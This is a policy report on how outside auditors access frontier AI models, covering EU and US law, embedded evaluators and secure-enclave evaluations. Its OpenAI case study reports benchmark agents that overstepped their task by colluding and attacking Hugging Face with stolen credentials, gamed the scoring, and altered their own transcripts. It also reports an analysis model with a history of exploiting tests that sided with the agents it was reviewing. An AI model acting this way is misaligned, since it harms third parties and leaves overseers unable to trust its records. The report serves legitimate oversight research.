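This omission is serious if an AI model reads most of the evidence. Two AAL-2 audits of identical records would get the same label even if one used a frontier model and the other used a model as small and lenient as the weakest judge in Gautam and colleagues' experiment. A better scheme would require the auditor to name the model it used, plant some known faults in the evidence, and report how many the model found and how many false alarms it raised.

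### European Union: the power to demand access

Of the authorities considered here, the European Commission has the broadest legal power to inspect AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92, summarised on the Commission's *Article 92* page, allows its AI Office to evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and to appoint independent experts to do this.

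The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission may request access to a model through an API, as well as source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may also request any level of access that the developer's own employees have. Each request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

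Two provisions address ways a developer could frustrate an audit while technically cooperating. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the access, so a developer cannot offer an interface too slow to be useful. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. The developer would still know which connection belonged to the Commission and could route it to a substitute model, although access to the hosting infrastructure would make that riskier.

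The regulation protects trade secrets mainly by placing duties on the people who see them. Experts must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain security procedures, which the Commission assesses before appointing them. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails in these duties, and a developer can object to one who lacks independence. If the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer can see the documents behind the accusations, with other parties' business secrets removed. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and they may not show it to the developer.

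The regulation's provisions on evaluations do not mention the experts' AI tools, so they neither guarantee nor forbid a free choice of tools. In practice, the duty of confidentiality would make it hard to justify sending one developer's source code to another developer's hosted model. The independence rules may also matter, because before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers in the past 12 months. Read literally, that includes a business subscription to a frontier model. An expert who uses a local model avoids both problems.

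The Commission might also use the developer's own model to read the evidence. It can ask for employee-level access, high capacity and no logging, which together would keep the company from seeing the experts' questions. The regulation leaves open whether a power to evaluate a model extends to using it as an assistant.

### The Code of Practice

Most outside testing in Europe will probably happen without a formal demand from the Commission. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which under the Code may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but accept that others may interpret the Code differently.

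Some of the Code's provisions are more specific. It treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators who monitor a model after its release should get the version with the fewest safeguards and its chains of thought. Evaluation teams should also receive the system prompt, training data and past test results where these are relevant to the risk and the method.

Charnock and colleagues expect developers to protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, redactions and records of what each evaluator opened. None of the provisions they discuss covers evaluators' AI tools, so developers and evaluators are left to negotiate which ones can be used. A developer could then approve only its own model, and an evaluator who depended on the developer's goodwill would find it hard to refuse.

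### California and New York: published promises

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups them with laws under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. Before Illinois passed its law, another firm, Akerman, wrote that neither state yet had a clear mechanism for checking that developers follow their own frameworks.

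Neither law therefore gives an outside auditor a right to see anything. The public can read what the companies publish, but the companies may redact trade secrets. A developer may still hire an auditor, but their contract determines what the auditor can see and which AI tools the auditor may use.

### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Illinois went further in July 2026, when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act made it the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year will need an annual audit from 1 January 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first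 violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, specifies how the audits would work. According to LegiScan's summary in *IL SB0315* (2026), the final bill also contains rules on audit access, reporting and publication, though their wording may differ from the amendment's.

Under the amendment, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act.

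The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which include following its own published framework, but does not assess the quality of that framework. The audit therefore relies mostly on outside-the-box access, and it is unclear whether "materials" would cover querying an unreleased model, let alone inspecting its weights.

Developers have strong protection for their trade secrets. They can restrict note-taking and copying, forbid auditors to keep or remove documents, and require them to read everything on the premises. The developer publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the amendment allows redactions in their version too. The developer has to describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

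The audit provisions do not mention AI tools, but these security rules could still control their use. An AI model cannot read a document unless someone copies the text into it, so a developer that restricts copying can decide which model the auditor uses, or whether it uses one at all. The auditor could object that it cannot read a year of records without a model, but the amendment gives it a right to materials and does not mention computing power or software. The auditor's report must describe its methods, so readers may learn which model read the evidence, unless the developer redacts that information.

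### The case for compelled access

When access is voluntary, the developer decides who gets access, to what and for how long, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Evaluators who want to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient. Shevlane accepts that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and suggests that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers set up a programme with an independent body between developers and researchers, so that developers would no longer choose their own examiners.

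A legal requirement would also be fairer to cooperative companies, because it would put the same burden on every developer it covers. When access is voluntary, a developer that opens its records spends staff time, risks a leak and may delay a release, while rivals that keep their records closed avoid all three.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between the models available to a laboratory's staff and those available to outsiders may grow. It argues for giving both groups the same access, partly because outsiders could then put very large amounts of AI labour into making AI safe. An auditor with the same access as staff could use the developer's best unreleased model, but none of the American laws requires developers to allow this.

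### The case against it

Security is the most serious objection, especially because the Commission can request a model's weights. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

There is less evidence for these dangers than the number of warnings suggests. Most of the real cases that Hurel and colleagues cite do not involve evaluators. They include a former Google employee's alleged theft of trade secrets and the theft of login tokens from a sales chatbot. The study also excludes access by regulators, so it offers only indirect evidence about access compelled by law. The closest case is the LLaMA leak, which happened because Meta distributed copies of the model. That is a good reason for a law to favor supervised access over distributing copies, though only a weak argument against having a law at all.

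For the largest companies, the time an audit takes is a stronger objection than its cost. A $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of the revenue at which the Illinois duty begins. But someone has to answer the auditors' questions while the company prepares a release, and the model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the auditors end up testing the wrong version.

Companies may also do no more than the law requires. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and Illinois's law is open to this risk because its audit checks a company against standards the company wrote itself. A developer with a vague framework would pass more easily than one that had made demanding promises. Cotra's complaint that the field has no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control also applies, since auditors have no common standard for judging a company on that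 risk.

Compelled access also does not make a weak auditing model more capable. Legislators could help by requiring developers to supply enough computing power for auditors to run a strong open-weight model of their choice where the evidence is held. Brundage and colleagues call for adequate computing resources, which is part of what auditors would need, but the Illinois amendment gives auditors no right to them.

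## Evaluators working on the developer's premises

A developer that will not let its records off its premises can have the auditor work there. The evidence stays on the developer's computers, and only the auditor's report has to leave. The auditor can also use one of the developer's own strong models to read internal code or raw chains of thought without showing them to another company.

The drawback of working on the developer's premises is that the developer provides the workspace, the data and usually the model, and often reads the report before the public does. Some visits last a few days and concern a single incident. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within the company for longer, with access close to an employee's.

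### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack in July and August 2026, working at OpenAI's offices. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. METR published the results on 26 August with an unusually frank account of how the work went.

In July, OpenAI had tens of thousands of AI agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. OpenAI first said that its models broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so they could cheat it. Agents often recognised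 that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

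METR took no payment but accepted free API credits, and it used about $400,000 worth in six days. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this amount would cover the full cost of some limited audits, so using AI to read material can cost as much as the rest of an audit.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that any redaction important to the conclusions is disclosed in the report. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

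### How the evidence grew

The original plan was a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also provided the contents of the agents' main message board, over 70,000 messages and files, but these arrived late on the last day.

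On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators used the messages to test how complete the transcripts were. They took a random sample of messages and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

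OpenAI then collected about 1,200 transcripts with a simpler and broader search, and invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August. Some of these transcripts were already in the earlier set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300. This time, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the set.

Other auditors could copy this method, which uses one set of records to measure what is missing from another. It worked because OpenAI handed over both sets and the message board carried most of the agents' communication. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

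Even in the larger set, agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who has every file the developer has can therefore still be misled if the audited system was able to change the files.

Keeping the evidence on the premises also made the report harder to write. After the first visit, OpenAI sent the partly written draft to the investigators' own accounts, and they finished it elsewhere, without the data. METR notes that, as a result, it could not confirm who had assigned an agent to look for Hugging Face passwords.

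### The model that read the transcripts

The investigators did most of the analysis with agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They used GPT-5.6 Terra to sort messages by topic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the company's flagship and Terra as a capable, cheaper option.

METR does not explain why it chose Sol over other companies' models, but OpenAI had made Sol by far the easiest choice. The credits were for Sol, and when anti-hacking filters blocked some of the early work, OpenAI turned them off. It also supplied a version of the model without the usual restrictions.

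Speed was another advantage. OpenAI initially let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one search through all 1,300 would involve 6.5 billion tokens. That would take about two hours and 40 minutes at the lower limit and 16 minutes at the higher one. The investigators ran twelve such searches. They would have needed a great deal of hardware to match that speed with a local open-weight model.

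METR doesn't mention a ban on using other models. OpenAI may have imposed one, or the investigators may never have asked to use another model. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty snippets of raw chain of thought, so it probably would not have sent 1,300 full transcripts to Anthropic or Google. But it would have had less reason to object to an open-weight model running on its own machines.

The investigators could not use the more capable unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI calls it a "highly-persistent internal model". The company said its own researchers could not use it either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. If so, this was a safety precaution that applied to everyone and did not widen the access gap. METR had received more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic,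 Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, along with raw chains of thought.

Still, without the model, the investigators could not rerun an agent under slightly different conditions to test an explanation of its behaviour, and could only interpret what it had already written.

### What the AI analysts got wrong

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. METR describes several errors:

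- One agent left out a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten results, of which only three to six were real.
- An early search for deception missed the altered transcripts. A later search aimed at them found 96 but still missed several, probably because the alterations were often too complex for Sol to follow.

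The most worrying error was one of judgment. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators then had a second analysis agent, using the same model, review the case, and it made the mistake worse. It suggested that the first agent might have overstated how bad the behaviour was, since other agents in the attack had approved it.

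METR found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The report's anecdotes may therefore present the agents' motives too charitably or exaggerate how impressive and well organised the agents were.

People checked some of this work by reading many of the messages and selected parts of many transcripts, and by testing some methods against known answers. For example, the transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the analysis agents wrote software to estimate it. OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

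Claims about why an agent had done something were much harder to check, because a short passage made little sense without its context. An analysis agent had also picked out most of the passages that people read, so they had little chance of noticing what it had missed. The investigators read some passages at random, which helps a little. They also ran out of time to use much of the analysis from three of their twelve searches.

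METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that, without AI, an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

### Weakness, shared faults and control

Sol was probably weaker than the main model it was auditing, it shared some of that model's faults, and the audited company supplied it. These three problems have different remedies.

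The capability gap is the least troubling of these problems here. Sol was OpenAI's best public model, so working on the premises gave the investigators a stronger model than an auditor with a modest local one would have had. In most of the errors that METR describes, Sol showed less care or judgment than a person would have, and there is no evidence on whether the unreleased model would have made fewer of them. Sol seems to have failed on the altered transcripts because they were complex, so a stronger model might have followed them better.

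Shared faults are a bigger concern, because Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted. It also had a record of cheating on tests. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR detected more exploitation of tests by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. A model with these habits may not recognise the same behaviour as a problem when it reads about it. Judges also tend to favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, even when the judges don't intend to deceive anyone.

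Sol could also have been deliberately deceptive. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have caught a lie. It was concerned that reading about so much collusion might have made Sol more likely to collude. The investigators' finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans depends partly on Sol's searches, so it is among the findings that a dishonest Sol would have distorted most.

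A model from another company would have been a useful check. In June, METR (2026) had judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, so a rival's best model would probably have read the transcripts about as well. METR describes no such check in its report.

OpenAI's control of the model would be a problem even if Sol were perfectly capable and honest, because the company could have watched the investigators' questions or altered the model. There is no sign that OpenAI did either. The company made the model faster and less restricted whenever the investigators needed that, but they had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

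Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Using the unreleased model would have narrowed the capability gap, but that model had played a much larger part in the attack than Sol. An open-weight model would have been more independent but probably weaker. With a budget of $400,000, it would have been sensible to use Sol for the full search and pay for an unrelated model to reread a random sample.

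### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but here too the audited company paid for the AI used in the audit, by giving METR free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis.

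Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. One benchmark measure gave 1.9, but reasonable changes to the analysis produced results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

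The benchmark results allow a wide range of answers, and readers cannot judge whether the evidence that Anthropic redacted justified settling on a figure near two. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of evidence is missing.

The report from the shorter investigation, at OpenAI, is easier for outsiders to examine. OpenAI's redactions mostly concerned details such as how it had trained the unreleased model and how large the agents' budgets were, and readers can still check many of METR's claims against quoted messages. Much of the difference is due to the subject matter. A description of how agents misbehaved does little to help a rival build a model, whereas an explanation of why research has become faster could help a great deal.

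### From visits to employee-like access

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for putting evaluators inside companies permanently. It points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, whereas the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks could also come from models that a company uses internally but has not released. An outsider who sees only the model cannot tell whether the company monitors every use of it or how the company reacts to warnings.

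Apollo stands to gain work from this argument, but METR's experience at OpenAI supports it. The investigators arrived after the event, and the rules kept them from asking how training had led to it. An evaluator who was already on site in May might have seen the first message boards.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work in Anthropic's offices, using company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic said it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

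OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Each assessor gets only "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what its assessment requires.

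The assessors also have different jobs. Apollo will test four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, including whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the company gives the public less assurance than one written for outsiders.

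| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |
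| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Office space, company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions of sensitive findings |
| Apollo embedded at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

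Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, a restriction that could matter more than the redactions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but employees' informal remarks are one of the main things an embedded evaluator can learn that a visitor given only documents cannot. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

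OpenAI has also promised Apollo the tools and computing power for independent testing. This would best address the problems with METR's August investigation if Apollo could use the computing power to run a model that OpenAI did not make.

### The price in independence

The harshest criticism of these arrangements is that the company can end them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

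Gyges cites METR's own disclosures to support the charge of closeness. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

METR refuses payment for its assessments, but it says on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that needs $400,000 of computing for six days' work would struggle to replace them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. METR arguably lacks operational independence when it uses a company's own models to evaluate that company.

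METR had addressed the problem in its OpenAI report, three weeks before Gyges wrote. It acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and METR admitted that this affected some decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions. METR also thought developers needed some encouragement to share information about serious incidents voluntarily.

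METR has been willing to criticise its hosts. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the size, wording and interpretation of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. After reading the private version of the August risk report, METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. As Brinsa reports, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than Anthropic's phrase, "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic gave METR more access after the May review, so criticism does not automatically lead to exclusion.

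This record is good evidence that METR does not simply approve whatever it sees. It is weaker evidence that METR's criticism is as strong as it would be if access were guaranteed, because outsiders cannot compare the published reports with the ones METR would have written in that case. METR's admission about its drafting decisions suggests that the reports would differ somewhat.

Redaction makes this harder to settle because readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the evaluator, whose independence is in dispute. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of the Anthropic arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat METR's analysis and publish its own conclusion without revealing any more of Anthropic's secrets. Anthropic could arrange this now, although an evaluator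 that also depended on its invitation would have some of the same reasons to be lenient.

Only an outside authority can fully remove the threat of exclusion. The European Commission's power to demand employee-level access comes closest to doing so, because a developer cannot withdraw that access after a bad report. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company could reduce the pressure by committing to a fixed term of several years and giving up the right to choose the evaluator's replacement. Public or pooled funding for computing would also help, since an evaluator could then afford to check the host's model with another company's model or an open-weight one.

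## Running the audited model inside a secure enclave

An auditor working on a developer's premises has to trust the developer's computers. Enclaves, or hardware-isolated computing environments, can reduce the need for this trust. The developer loads its model into the enclave, the auditor loads the test, and neither can read what the other supplied.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation requires protecting both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets, and that existing methods do particularly little to protect the evaluator's.

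### How an enclave works

The operator of an ordinary cloud server can read the memory of the programs running on it. In an enclave, the processor encrypts that memory with a key it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown. It decrypts data only to work on it and encrypts the results before storing them, so an administrator who copied the memory would get nothing readable. Enclaves also disable debugging tools, which an operator could otherwise use to watch or alter a running program (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, *Confidential Inference Systems*, 2025). Large models run on GPUs, so the protection must cover them too. Nvidia's H100 GPU has its own enclave features and exchanges encrypted data with the main processor.

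Isolation is of little use if the enclave runs the wrong program, so as it starts, the enclave computes a hash of each piece of software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, so the hashes cover everything from the start-up code to the audit program.

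The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce the attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signature derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The developer and the auditor each give the enclave a random number to include in the attestation, so no one can pass off an old attestation as new.

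A hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know which program it came from. Trask and colleagues want engineers to build every layer from public source code, using a process that produces an identical file each time. The auditor, or anyone the auditor trusts, can then rebuild the software and compare the hashes.

The developer has encrypted the weights and the auditor has encrypted the test questions, and they send the decryption keys only after these checks pass. The attestation includes a public key that the enclave has just generated, and both sides use it to encrypt their decryption keys so that only this enclave can recover them. If any hash is wrong, they withhold the keys, and the operator cannot read the files.

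The enclave decrypts the weights and questions, runs the test and sends the result to the recipients both sides agreed on. Its software has no remote login and no other way to send data out. The enclave then shuts down, and the memory key disappears.

This becomes harder when the code is also secret. A developer's code for running a model can reveal the architecture, and an auditor's code can reveal how the auditor grades answers. OpenMined's software, PySyft, requires both sides to approve all the code before it runs, but a companion tool lets each side black out sensitive parts. The tool confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This protects the auditor's questions, but it provides much less evidence that the hidden code runs the model the developer named, since any neural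 network is a long series of such operations.

### What each side still has to trust

Both sides depend on the chip's manufacturer. If its signing keys leaked, anyone who obtained them could forge attestations. The manufacturer also keeps the chip's lowest layers of software secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild them and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues consider the remaining risk small for users who believe the cloud provider and the manufacturer have too little incentive to collude against them.

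The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) describes enclaves as a valuable extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclave hardware, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. ANSSI advises anyone worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own protected machines. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation also cannot rule out a flaw or backdoor in the software it measures.

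It therefore matters a great deal who runs the machine.

| Who runs the machine | Secrets most exposed to the operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The auditor's questions and methods | The Gemini test of 2026, on Google's cloud |
| The auditor | The developer's weights and code | None of the pilots described here |
| A third company | Both sides' secrets | The GPT-2 test of 2024, on Microsoft's cloud |

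A developer will prefer to keep the machine, since its weights then never leave its control. For the auditor, this is close to the situation ANSSI warns about, because the operator has a reason to want the auditor's questions. A third company with no interest in the weights or the questions would usually be a better host. Medicine already has a similar arrangement. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that the MedPerf testing platform now uses enclaves on Google's cloud to evaluate medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

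Developers have reasons besides auditing to invest in this hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND study that strongly recommends using enclaves to protect the weights of models whose theft would be especially dangerous. A developer that followed this advice would already have much of the equipment needed for an enclave audit.

### The GPT-2 rehearsal

The 2024 test by Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of the public biology dataset CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's confidential questions. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how each side also supplied a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write and debug the evaluation without seeing the "real" model or data.

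With everyone on the same call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest preparing, reviewing and approving the computation. A real test would have far more than five questions, so running it would take a larger share of the time. The review would also be harder, because a developer would normally want to hide the model's architecture, which the auditor could see in full in this test.

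Participants also found the system showed them too much technical detail. They suggested something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making users read its certificates.

### Linking the audit to the model customers use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to show that a company's customers are using the model that passed the audit. An enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record of the result, with hashes of the model and the test. The company later runs the model for customers in another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the public record and stops if they differ. Each answer carries a signature linking it to the audited model.

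This would defeat the trick of giving auditors a well-behaved substitute, as long as the company serves its customers from enclaves. A customer who received a harmful answer could also use the signature to prove to a regulator that an audited model produced it.

The Cambridge team's small prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts for each, in enclaves on Amazon's cloud that had no GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave slightly more than doubled the cost, and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by almost 22. Together, they made the audit about 48 times as expensive as running the model on a GPU without an enclave. The paper's headline figure, 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, leaves out the cost of the enclave itself.

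To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave and the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU, though other settings also differed. A signed record shows that the compressed model came from the original, and the researchers treat an audit of one as a reasonable approximation of an audit of the other. That may be acceptable for a test of politeness, but in a search for dangerous knowledge, the compressed model might fail to answer questions that the original could answer, and the auditor would then clear a model that should have caused alarm. GPU enclaves have much more memory, which makes compression less necessary.

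### The double-blind test of Gemini

OpenMined thought the GPT-2 test had missed the central goal of having two organisations protect their actual secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the 2026 pilot met that goal. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed-weight model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark built by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a separate test, using its own private prompts to look for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

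The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Gemini ran on a single H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them, and its staff decrypted and graded the replies.

Trask and colleagues' technical report on the pilot shows that the procedure works, but it gives no safety scores, so the public did not learn whether Gemini passed. It also gives no price. Its figure for the enclave's computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement in the pilot.

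Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in their 27 August announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report supports a weaker claim. Google owned the model and ran the cloud. Its engineers judged it too much work to rebuild Gemini entirely from open-source parts, so neither AVERI's inspection nor the approved-list check could cover all the code. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

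AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, which was reasonable if the main worry was accidental leaks. With an ordinary API, test questions can end up in a log and then in the training data without anyone intending it. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of the 31 models examined. In the pilot, someone at Google would have had to subvert the company's own security to get the prompts. An auditor who suspects the developer of deliberate cheating would also need a different cloud, an independent attestation service and no hidden code.

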